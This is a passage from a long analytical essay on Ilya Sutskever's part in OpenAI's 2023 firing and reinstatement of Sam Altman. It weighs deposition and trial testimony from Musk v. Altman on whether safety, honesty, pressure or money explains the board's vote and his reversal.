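Sutskever was also responsible for some of the secrecy. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he believed that, if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. These precautions were not unreasonable, since Altman had a seat on the board and turned out to have enormous support. But they meant that hardly anyone outside the small group could question the accusations or warn the directors how employees would react. So the inexperience Sutskever blames was partly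 his own, although he didn't say so.

His most specific second thoughts are about evidence. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he had passed on several of her claims without checking them with the people involved. When Eddy asked why he had not tried to verify one of them, about Brockman's departure from an earlier job, he said it hadn't occurred to him. She then asked about a claim involving a safety review of a new OpenAI model, and whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed the review. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but realised in hindsight that he didn't, because he had only heard about it second-hand.

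Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. Sutskever said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". This is the closest he comes in the published testimony to doubting his case against Altman, but he was admitting only to having been too sure of one accusation, not to thinking it was false.

OpenAI's lawyers had an interest in making the firing look careless, and Eddy designed her questions to bring out its faults. But she had asked whether the process was "correct", and Sutskever himself chose the words "rushed" and "inexperienced".

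### The missing answer on page 169

Only an excerpt of Sutskever's deposition transcript became public, and it has a gap where he was asked to explain Altman's return. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, got Sutskever to agree that the board had eventually decided to resign and restore Altman, and then asked why. Sutskever asked whether he meant why the board did it or "why I supported this". Molo said he was asking about the board first. The excerpt stops there, on page 169, and resumes on page 300.

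Sutskever had distinguished his own reasons from the board's and seemed ready to discuss either. If Molo went on to ask for Sutskever's reasons, the answer would be in the 130 missing pages, and it would be the fullest sworn explanation of the reversal.

Page 300 begins with his reply to a question that is also missing. He said that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be someone "very good with the way of power", and that choosing one would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought anyone who could be described as a saint would find it very hard to get the job, though it was worth trying. This view might help explain why he came to find Altman's return tolerable. If whoever runs such a company is likely to be a skilled politician, replacing the chief executive achieves less than it appears to. But he described this as his view "right now", in October 2025,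 and he may not have held it in November 2023.

The reports of his trial testimony make up for some of this, but they are selective too, and they differ on what he did. Reuters says that he "voted to reinstate Altman", and the CNN report that Wang includes says nearly the same. Ortutay and O'Brien and Observer mention only that he signed a letter or petition. Both versions could be true, because he was still a director when the two sides reached their deal and could have signed on Monday, then voted for the deal a day or two later. In the deposition he used the looser word "supported". His signature is well documented, while the vote rests on two short press summaries that don't say when or how he cast it.

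None of these four accounts mentions anyone asking Sutskever what he meant by his post. He has explained under oath why he wanted Altman back, and he has criticised how the board removed him. Connecting those answers to the words "deeply regret" requires an inference, though a fairly easy one.

### What he regretted

The timing suggests that Sutskever regretted the damage that followed the firing, rather than his judgement of Altman or the way the board acted on it. On Friday he was still defending the firing to the staff, and he already knew what was in the memo, who had supplied it and how quickly the directors had moved. Between then and Monday morning he learned that Altman's supporters were prepared to leave and that Microsoft was prepared to hire them. It is hard to find anything else that could have changed his mind so fast.

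This fits Sutskever's own words, since he wrote about harm and reunion in the post and talked at the trial about the company being destroyed. If the staff had not cared, as he expected, there is no sign that he would have apologised. His account of his motives calls for caution mainly because it is his own, he gave most of it years later, and rescuing a company is a flattering reason to have changed sides.

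Sutskever's regret about the method is real but probably came later. He first clearly criticized the process in his own words in 2025, although he had signed a letter complaining about it in 2023. His regret about the method is also hard to separate from regret about the consequences. A slower and better explained dismissal might not have set off the revolt, so he could sensibly regret the haste because of what it led to.

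The evidence that he changed his mind about Altman is much weaker. He signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and when he left in May 2024 he expressed confidence in OpenAI's safety, which one would not expect from someone who thought a liar was running it. Reuters reports, though, that at the trial he confirmed he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He was describing conduct from before the firing, so he may think better of Altman now. But he could have told the jury, which was hearing a great deal about Altman's honesty, that he had misjudged Altman, and no report of his testimony has him saying so.

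## Whether the board dismissed Altman over safety or over honesty

Hinton assumes that Sutskever voted against Altman over safety. He was blunter in June 2024, four months before the remark, when he told Bloomberg that people "interested in safety like Ilya Sutskever" wanted to spend heavily on it and people interested in profits, like Altman, didn't (repeated in Fortune, 2024). But Sutskever's main complaint under oath was that Altman lied, and Toner, who voted with him, has given much the same reason. If that was the only reason, Hinton was proud of his student for acting on safety when he was acting on a slightly different concern.

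### The directors' account

When the directors announced the firing, the only reason they gave was that Altman had not been candid with them. Toner said later in 2023 that they had fired him because they did not trust him, not over AI safety. Some people still suspected that a technical advance had frightened the board. Toner rejected that idea in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board.

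Fortune (2024) listed Toner's examples in a separate article. She said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 without warning the board, and that Altman didn't tell the directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on several occasions, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. Safety therefore comes into her account as one of the subjects on which she says Altman misled the board.

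She testified similarly in Musk v. Altman, saying in a video that jurors watched in May 2026 that there had been "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien report that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Jurors also heard a former director who had voted to remove Altman describe a "toxic culture of lying", Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

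Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the vote, supported Toner's account of ChatGPT's release. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening without any communication to the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

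Whatever their real motives, the directors had some reason to cite dishonesty rather than safety. Investors and judges readily accept lying to the board as a ground for dismissal. If the directors had said Altman was careless with a dangerous technology, they would have had to prove that the technology was dangerous and that they understood it better than he did.

### What WilmerHale found

The closest thing to an outside check on the directors' account is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and read more than 30,000 documents.

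OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The law firm concluded that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. The lawyers thought the announcement of 17 November accurately stated the directors' reasons. Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024).

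The review's published summary is the most direct evidence against Hinton's assumption, but there are reasons to be careful with it. OpenAI kept the full report private, and the board that commissioned the review was formed under the deal that brought Altman back. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, at least two of whom they vetoed, though he described Microsoft's part as making suggestions.

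On the other hand, D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and was still a director when the board unanimously backed Altman in March 2024. He was well placed to object if the summary had badly misstated his reasons for that vote. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Summers, the other new director who oversaw the review, but by then he was too far removed from the review to assess it.

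The summary is also less favourable to Altman than it might look. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) went too far in taking this to mean that the board should not have fired him, because a board may be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. WilmerHale endorsed the November announcement as an accurate record of the directors' reasons, which does not mean it agreed with them.

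The findings about "product safety or security" and the pace of development rule out the most popular theories of 2023, that the directors feared a particular model or thought OpenAI was moving too fast. The findings don't rule out that the directors thought a chief executive they couldn't trust was the wrong person to build AGI.

### The memo

Sutskever wrote the memo after discussing Altman with the independent directors, one of whom, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that he held this view at the time and had already shared it with the directors. He also sent them a similar memo criticising Brockman. In 2025, Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received it.

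At his deposition, lawyers for the two sides questioned Sutskever about parts of the Altman memo. In it, he claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected the demands of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He also wrote that Altman had told him and Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he described "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she had given Altman feedback.

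Most of this could have happened at any company with ambitious managers. Only one of the passages the lawyers discussed, on the review of a new model, is directly about safety. The lawyers chose what to ask about, so the balance of the whole document may be different. Still, it is striking that the shortage of computing power on Sutskever's own Superalignment team doesn't come up. If the shortage had already begun, it was the obvious evidence for him to use if he wanted to show that Altman put profits before safety.

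The timing is also evidence against a single safety scare being the cause. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for a year or more, since about when ChatGPT came out or earlier. He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman hadn't been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which eventually happened through a series of departures. He had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

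Sutskever and Toner also don't look much like a safety faction. In October 2023, a few weeks before the vote, Toner published an article criticising OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported asking her to go. He may have objected only to a director criticising her own company in public, but if he had seen the board as divided between people who cared about safety and people who didn't, he would probably have been slower to support her removal.

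The memo's main weakness as evidence is that it includes second-hand claims Sutskever hadn't checked. He heard the Y Combinator story, for example, from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He didn't ask Lightcap about it or speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is useful mainly as "an invitation for further investigation". In this case nobody seems to have investigated much further, since WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

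The case against Altman depended heavily on Murati, and her testimony matters more than the memo, which she largely stood by. Khaleej Times reported that in a recorded deposition shown to jurors in May 2026, she said Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, and that he was "creating chaos". Asked whether she had found him candid and honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. This is first-hand evidence given under oath, although she now runs a rival AI company. It does not independently confirm the memo, because she was the source for most of it.

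Yet Murati, who supplied most of the evidence of Altman's dishonesty, wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they fired him. She said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Perhaps she thought his faults were serious but tolerable, or perhaps she thought them intolerable until she saw what removing him would do.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

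The link between honesty and safety is clearest in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of a model OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip that review. Dupré reports that when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever gave the episode its own section in the memo, and in the heading he accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, whom Sutskever took to be OpenAI's general counsel.

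If Murati is right, Altman told a lie that could have let a model reach customers without a safety review. But the testimony doesn't quite establish that. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, Sutskever said he didn't know. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted knowing Altman's position on this review only second-hand. Murati heard Altman's statement herself, so she is a much better witness to what he said. But Kwon would be the better witness to what the lawyers had advised, and Altman may have misunderstood him.

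OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, long after Sutskever had begun to think about removing Altman. The episode can't have started his distrust, though it may have strengthened it.

One can argue that the firing was about safety even if the DSB episode didn't cause it. The board's job was to make sure that OpenAI built AGI safely, and the independent directors depended on Altman and his staff to tell them what the company was building and which checks it had passed. If what he told them was unreliable, they couldn't know whether OpenAI was being careful, and they might not find out before something went wrong. On this view, a director could truthfully say that the firing was about trust and still have acted because of the danger. Toner's complaint about the safety processes fits this view well, as does the DSB episode, in which the possibly false information went to the executive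 responsible for the technology.

Sutskever made a version of this argument at the trial, where he used the phrase "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters. He explained that executives need correct information to achieve such a goal. This argument is general, since lying executives would also be bad for a company trying to cure cancer or land people on Mars. It implies that dishonesty would damage efforts to build safe AGI, but it doesn't show that he acted out of fear of unsafe AGI.

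TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. This is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason, unless the directors were bothered by how Altman had dealt with them over the deployment rather than by the deployment itself. The same article also mentions complaints by Sutskever and Murati about Altman's conflict-averse management style, which have little to do with safety.

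At a company whose purpose is to build a dangerous technology safely, almost any fault in the chief executive can count as a safety problem, including bad hiring or sloppy accounts. The claim that the vote was about safety is therefore only interesting if the fault affected safety more directly than that. Toner's complaint about safety processes and Murati's account of the DSB meet this test, but they are two examples among many, and Altman's accusers mostly talk about the others.

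On this evidence, the directors probably fired Altman because they didn't trust him, and safety was one reason trust mattered so much at OpenAI. A director with no particular fear of AI could have cast the same vote, since ordinary companies' boards also fire chief executives they think have lied to them. The vote is therefore weaker evidence of Sutskever's fear of AI than Hinton's praise implies, and the founding of the Superalignment team is better evidence. Hinton's description of a fight between safety and profits fits Leike's resignation in May 2024 much more closely than the vote, and he may have confused the two.

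### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman denied the charge of dishonesty in general terms. Molo began cross-examining him on 12 May 2026 by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that, Bloomberg Government reported. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said that he typically did but had occasionally lied, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. That admission shouldn't count for much against him, since anyone who claimed never to have lied would have been less believable.

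Molo also pressed him on the former directors' accusations. Gold and Delouya, in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. A careful witness might answer that way to avoid agreeing to a lawyer's summary of someone else's statements. But neither their report nor Ortutay and O'Brien's includes a reply from him to Murati's account of the DSB, the accusation that bears most directly on safety.

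Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of misunderstandings. California Insider quotes him as adding that he had only been trying to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity". A misunderstanding could explain the DSB episode if Kwon had said something ambiguous. It explains Toner's examples less convincingly, because she says the directors got wrong information about safety processes more than once and heard nothing about the Startup Fund.

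The jury didn't settle any of this, because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust when they moved the organisation away from its non-profit mission. He wanted the court to turn OpenAI back into a non-profit and remove both men from its leadership. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

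The verdict therefore concerned a deadline. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it was not asked whether the directors were right to fire Altman in 2023. The firing came up so much at the trial largely because Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios noted. Jurors could have believed all of Murati's testimony and still returned the same verdict.

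## Whether mission, pressure or money explains Sutskever's reversal

Evidence from Musk v. Altman made public in early 2026 includes a deposition in which a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had withdrawn his support for firing Altman. "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed," he answered, as quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). He gave the jury much the same explanation, calling his decision a "Hail Mary".

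It is still unclear why Sutskever cared so much about saving OpenAI. He might have thought AI would become more dangerous if the company collapsed, given in to colleagues and friends who wanted Altman back, or been protecting his shares, which were worth about $4 billion. Any of these motives would explain his concern, so the way to tell them apart is to ask what else each would have led him to do.

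### Toner's claim about the mission

If Sutskever reversed himself for the sake of safety, he must have judged that a broken OpenAI would be worse for the world than one run by Altman. OpenAI's executives and directors had argued about nearly the same question within hours of the firing.

*Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, gives the fullest account of that argument. On the Friday afternoon, about 15 executives gathered in a conference room, and the directors joined them remotely. The directors said Altman had lied to them but that they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

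This is probably the exchange behind Sutskever's "definitely 'No'" in the deposition. How far he disagreed with Toner depends on whether she said that destroying the company *could* be consistent with the mission or, as staff wrote in their letter, that it *would* be. "Could" implies only that such a situation is possible, which Sutskever accepted, while "would" implies that OpenAI was already in it. Sutskever remembered her putting it very directly, which favours "would". But he also testified that he didn't remember his own reaction at the time, so his "definitely" is less reliable than it sounds.

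Toner had a reasonable case even for the stronger version. The company was only a means to the charity's mission, as the 2019 post Sutskever co-wrote had made clear. The executives were now threatening to quit together unless the directors resigned that night. Giving in would show every later board that it couldn't fire a popular chief executive, and the power to do so was the main protection OpenAI's structure offered against a careless one.

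The directors also had specific worries about what they would be returning to. In her deposition, which Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the firing. Three concerned safety reviews: Altman's claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, his failure to disclose that OpenAI had released a GPT-4 test in India without a joint safety review, and what he said about the legal department and GPT-4 Turbo. Safety therefore makes up a larger share of the directors' complaints than of the passages of Sutskever's memo that lawyers discussed.

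The argument against Toner is that OpenAI's staff would have kept their knowledge if the company collapsed. If several hundred people who could build the next model moved together to another company, they would take the danger with them and leave the charity's directors with nothing to supervise. Letting the company die makes sense if that slows dangerous work or passes it to somebody more careful. On Friday, Toner could reasonably have expected one or the other. Nadella didn't suggest that Altman join Microsoft until Saturday, and he announced the plan just before midnight on Sunday.

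Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent Sunday in online meetings and said they were open to Altman's return if the two sides could agree on new directors, so by then Toner wasn't trying to let OpenAI die. The two sides were still arguing over who the new directors would be, whether Altman would get his board seat back, and whether a law firm should review his leadership.

This fits poorly with the idea that Sutskever switched for the sake of safety. The other three directors were already negotiating Altman's return under some supervision, and if Sutskever had the same aim, he could have stayed and helped them. Instead he signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign, which must have weakened their position. Perhaps he thought there was no time left to negotiate. People at OpenAI were panicking by then, and at 4.30 on Monday morning one frightened employee phoned D'Angelo to say that the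 company would collapse unless he stepped down within 30 minutes.

### The talks with Anthropic

On the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both worked at OpenAI. The leaders expressed excitement, and Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* opens with that detail. The leaders also raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever couldn't identify, and the talks ended almost at once.

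Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had opposed it, he said, "I just didn't want to."

On paper, a merger offered much of what a director who feared AI should have wanted. Altman would have been gone for good, and two of the leading laboratories would have stopped racing each other. The new management would have come from a company that Toner had praised in her October article for delaying a product instead of joining the "frantic corner-cutting" that she linked to ChatGPT. If safety had been Sutskever's main concern that weekend, he would probably have been tempted, or at least have had a safety objection ready when a lawyer asked for his reasons.

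Sutskever may have had good reasons, which he didn't spell out, for opposing a merger with Anthropic. He testified that he thought the demands Amodei had made while at OpenAI were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Staff who were ready to quit over Altman's firing would probably not have stayed to work for Amodei, so a merger could have driven them out too. Sutskever may also have doubted that Anthropic was any safer than OpenAI.

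The question also came near the end of a long day, from a lawyer, Eddy, who seemed to be building a case against Toner. Eddy had just asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the association. In these circumstances, he had little reason to volunteer a long answer.

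Even so, his opposition to the merger is weak evidence against the safety explanation. He seems to have wanted to save OpenAI in particular, which he had helped to found, rather than choose whichever arrangement was safest. That fits the affection for OpenAI in his post. He may also have sincerely believed that OpenAI's survival was good for safety, since founders of AI laboratories tend to think their own is the right one to build AGI. But in that case, his attachment to the company probably influenced his judgement about safety.

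### The choices on Monday 20 November

The table lists three options the directors might have considered on the Monday. The merger was probably no longer an option by then, since Sutskever was sure that the Anthropic talks had not taken place that day.

The first row depends on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under a 2023 agreement, Microsoft had rights to everything OpenAI had developed except AGI, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Staff who moved to Microsoft could therefore probably have kept working with the same models.

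| Choice | Who would control the staff and models | Who could overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm, with Shear in charge | OpenAI would keep its models but probably lose most of its staff to Microsoft, which could also use the models | The OpenAI board could overrule Shear. Only Microsoft could overrule Altman |
| Merge with Anthropic | Anthropic's leaders, though many staff would probably have gone to Microsoft | Whatever board the two sides agreed on. They never got that far |
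| Bring Altman back under a new board | Altman, with nearly all the staff and all the models still under the charity | The new board in law. In practice, perhaps only with the staff's consent |

In hindsight, the table supports a fairly good safety case for Altman's return, since it was the only choice that kept the people, the models and a charity's board together. But Sutskever did not have hindsight. By his own account, he was offline for most of the weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plan.

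Sutskever did know some of it. He was one of only about a dozen people who came to Shear's staff meeting on Sunday night, so he could see how little support the new chief executive had. By the time he signed the staff letter, he must also have known about Microsoft's job offers. As a director, he presumably knew roughly what Microsoft's contract allowed.

When Sutskever backed Altman's return, he can't have known who would be on the new board. D'Angelo didn't suggest Summers until Tuesday, and Altman dropped his demand for a seat only after that. The old directors had encouraged Taylor's appointment, but McCauley testified that she doubted he could be impartial. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before, and she recalled that Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. So Sutskever was accepting a board that might or might not have been willing to stand up to Altman.

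It is also unclear whether Sutskever had heard of Microsoft's plan when he decided to change sides. If he hadn't, he would have expected OpenAI's staff to scatter among several employers, including Google, which was already trying to recruit them. That might have hurt OpenAI but still slowed the race to build AGI. The best safety argument for bringing Altman back is that otherwise the same team would have worked with the same models at a company that no charity controlled. Sutskever could have made that argument on Monday, but he may not have known enough to make it on Sunday.

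A safety-minded director could have gone either way, as some made-up numbers illustrate. If OpenAI under Shear with its staff intact scores 100 for safety, Altman and the staff at Microsoft scores 0, and p is the chance that the staff really would leave, then holding firm scores 100 × (1 − p) on average. If Altman's return under a new board scores 50, holding firm is better only while p is below 50 per cent, and after more than 700 signatures most people would have put it higher. But a director who thought that a board that had just lost to Altman would never dare to fire him again might score his return at 10. Holding firm would then be better until p reached 90 per cent.

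Toner and Sutskever could therefore have been equally afraid of AI and equally sure that the staff were serious, but still have disagreed about the value of a new board. No testimony shows that Sutskever reasoned this way, but he would have had to if safety was why he switched.

### Colleagues and friends

Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, so he had to face the people he had upset. On Friday, the executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would quit if it did neither, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of the affair. On Saturday, Murati joined Altman's supporters at his house and told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive. This must have hit Sutskever hard, because she had given him most of his evidence against Altman. "I was concerned about the company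 completely blowing up," Murati later testified, according to Khaleej Times.

Sutskever also had a personal tie to Greg Brockman, having officiated at his wedding to Anna Brockman in OpenAI's office in 2019. On Sunday night, Anna Brockman came up to Sutskever in tears in the lobby of the company's office, tugged his arm and urged him to reconsider. He "stood stone-faced", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The next morning he posted that he regretted his part in the firing.

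Sutskever's reversal fits what one would expect if pressure moved him. He changed sides within hours of the scene in the lobby, when the pressure on him was at its worst, and at least a day before a settlement with the other three directors, who were less exposed to it. The post he wrote to explain himself was more about love and reunion than policy. D'Angelo, who got the call at 4.30 that morning, hung up and stayed on the board.

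Anna Brockman's appeal was not necessarily the turning point, even though it came last. By this account, Sutskever showed no sign of being moved. The appeal could still have changed his mind overnight, but so could other events that night, including Microsoft's announcement and the start of a mass revolt. He had also withstood pressure on Friday, when he heard the executives' threats and still defended the firing to staff. Because he was avoiding the internet, he probably missed much of the public campaign for Altman, such as the coloured hearts that Murati and dozens of employees posted on X.

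The main difficulty is that the 700 people who said they would leave were both pressuring the directors and telling them something important about what would happen to the company. Even a director who didn't care at all what his colleagues thought of him would have had to take their letter into account.

Friends appealed to Sutskever again after he resigned in May 2024, when he was no longer a director. Benzinga, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Murati and Brockman visited him at home with letters and cards from employees asking him to come back. He didn't return. This suggests that appeals from friends were not always enough to change his decisions, though he may well have been tempted, and turning down a job is much easier than watching a company fall apart.

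Sutskever's feelings about colleagues may also have influenced the firing. In October 2023 Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level. According to two people interviewed by the New York Times, Sutskever took this as a slight and told several directors that he might quit. His lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false". If the two people are right, his relations with the people around him probably affected both his turn against Altman and his reversal.

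Pressure very likely played some part in Sutskever's reversal, since few people could have ignored that weekend altogether. But the record doesn't show that it changed his mind except by convincing him that the company was about to collapse.

### Four billion dollars

Text messages between Altman, Nadella and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, revealed the size of Sutskever's stake. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*, explains that the three were discussing OpenAI's finances because Nadella had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other employee who wanted to come. Lightcap wrote that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares (those he already fully owned). Heath infers that Sutskever was probably the largest individual shareholder.

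This is the best evidence for the money explanation. Sutskever probably stood to lose more than anyone else if OpenAI collapsed. The messages also suggest that his compensation was in doubt, since Lightcap priced the deal both with and without him. He therefore had an obvious reason to want Altman back. There is no sign that he saw the messages, but he could have known without them that OpenAI shares would be worth very little if the staff left.

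Sutskever's vote to fire a successful chief executive shortly before a planned share sale doesn't rule out money as a motive for his reversal, because he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the firing. He may have thought on Thursday that his $4 billion in shares was safe and realised on Monday that it wasn't. He had once turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI, as he confirmed at the trial, according to Observer. That is to his credit, but turning down a salary in 2015 is different from facing the loss of $4 billion.

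Sutskever has denied under oath that he was concerned about losing his equity, but only on the Saturday after the firing. Molo had directed his attention "specifically" to that day, and Sutskever answered, "I was not concerned." Molo later began to ask whether he had been concerned at some other point, but withdrew the question before finishing it. The denial therefore doesn't cover Monday, when Sutskever changed sides after the staff revolt had made the threat to his shares much more serious.

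His lawyer also told him not to say how much his stake was worth. At the trial seven months later, he said it was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, Reuters reported. The stake made him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

These figures are hard to reconcile with the one from 2023. Four billion dollars was nearly 5 per cent of a company valued at $86 billion, while $7 billion is less than 1 per cent of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI by the time of the trial. He may have sold shares, new investors may have diluted his holding, or Lightcap may have counted the stake differently. He still had a large financial stake in OpenAI when he testified.

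OpenAI was probably also paying for his lawyers. When Molo asked at the deposition who was paying, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer, then withdrew the objection. Sutskever said he wasn't sure and had received no bills, but thought it was probably OpenAI "because I don't know who else it would be". It is odd that he didn't know, but the arrangement itself is not sinister, since companies often pay the legal costs of former directors and executives in cases about what they did in the job. He also testified that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers, that he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there and that he was getting no other financial benefit from the company.

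Sutskever's financial stake in OpenAI casts more doubt on the testimony that helped the company than on the testimony that hurt it. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and a victory for him could have lowered the value of Sutskever's shares. Sutskever therefore had a reason to protect OpenAI and Altman, but he still confirmed to the jury that he had accused Altman of lying. That admission is more believable because it went against his financial interest.

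Sutskever's remarks that helped OpenAI deserve more caution, particularly those about the board's inexperience and the rushed process, though WilmerHale's findings give them some independent support. The legal fees add very little to the problem, since even a large legal bill is tiny compared with a $7 billion stake.

His explanation of the reversal is harder to check, because it mainly helped his own reputation. Wanting to save the company sounds better than wanting to save his shares, and either motive would have led him to sign the same letter. The only real evidence that money moved him is that he had so much at stake. No one has testified that he mentioned the value of his shares when he opposed the merger with Anthropic. Witnesses describe his mood at only two moments that weekend, when he was unhappy about that merger and when he was silent in the lobby.

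## What each man has said and done since

### Sutskever's exit

Sutskever backed Altman's return but lost his board seat in the deal. A week later Altman wrote to staff that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that they were discussing how Sutskever could go on working at OpenAI. They never found a way, and for nearly six months Sutskever said almost nothing in public about Altman, the firing or his own plans. He had billions of dollars in OpenAI shares and no settled job there, which was reason enough to keep quiet whatever he thought.

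Sutskever broke his silence on 14 May 2024 by announcing on X that he was leaving OpenAI. He said he was confident that the company would build safe AGI under the leadership of Altman, Brockman and Murati, with Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist, in charge of research. He had earlier written memos against both Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's exit agreements gave him a financial reason not to criticise them, but he could have thanked everyone without endorsing their leadership. He may have come to think better of Altman, but his harsh testimony two years later suggests that he was only being generous in a farewell.

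In October 2025, Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever under oath why he had left OpenAI. Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". He said the company's purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research", and then that he had a new idea and wanted to try it. He didn't mention safety in any of these answers, although the company is called Safe Superintelligence. This was near the end of a seven-hour deposition, and he may have just wanted to finish. Still, if he had resigned in protest at OpenAI's carelessness, he would probably have said so when a lawyer opposing OpenAI asked why he left. He also testified that he had last spoken to Altman ten months to a year earlier, so they were still in touch months after he left.

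Hinton gave a different explanation on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025, when he said he thought Sutskever had left because of concerns about safety. He added that Sutskever didn't talk to him about what had happened at OpenAI. He was guessing from what he knew of Sutskever, so Sutskever's sworn answer is better evidence. Both explanations could be true, since the new research could have been safety research that Sutskever saw no chance of doing at OpenAI, where his team had gone short of chips.

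### Safe Superintelligence

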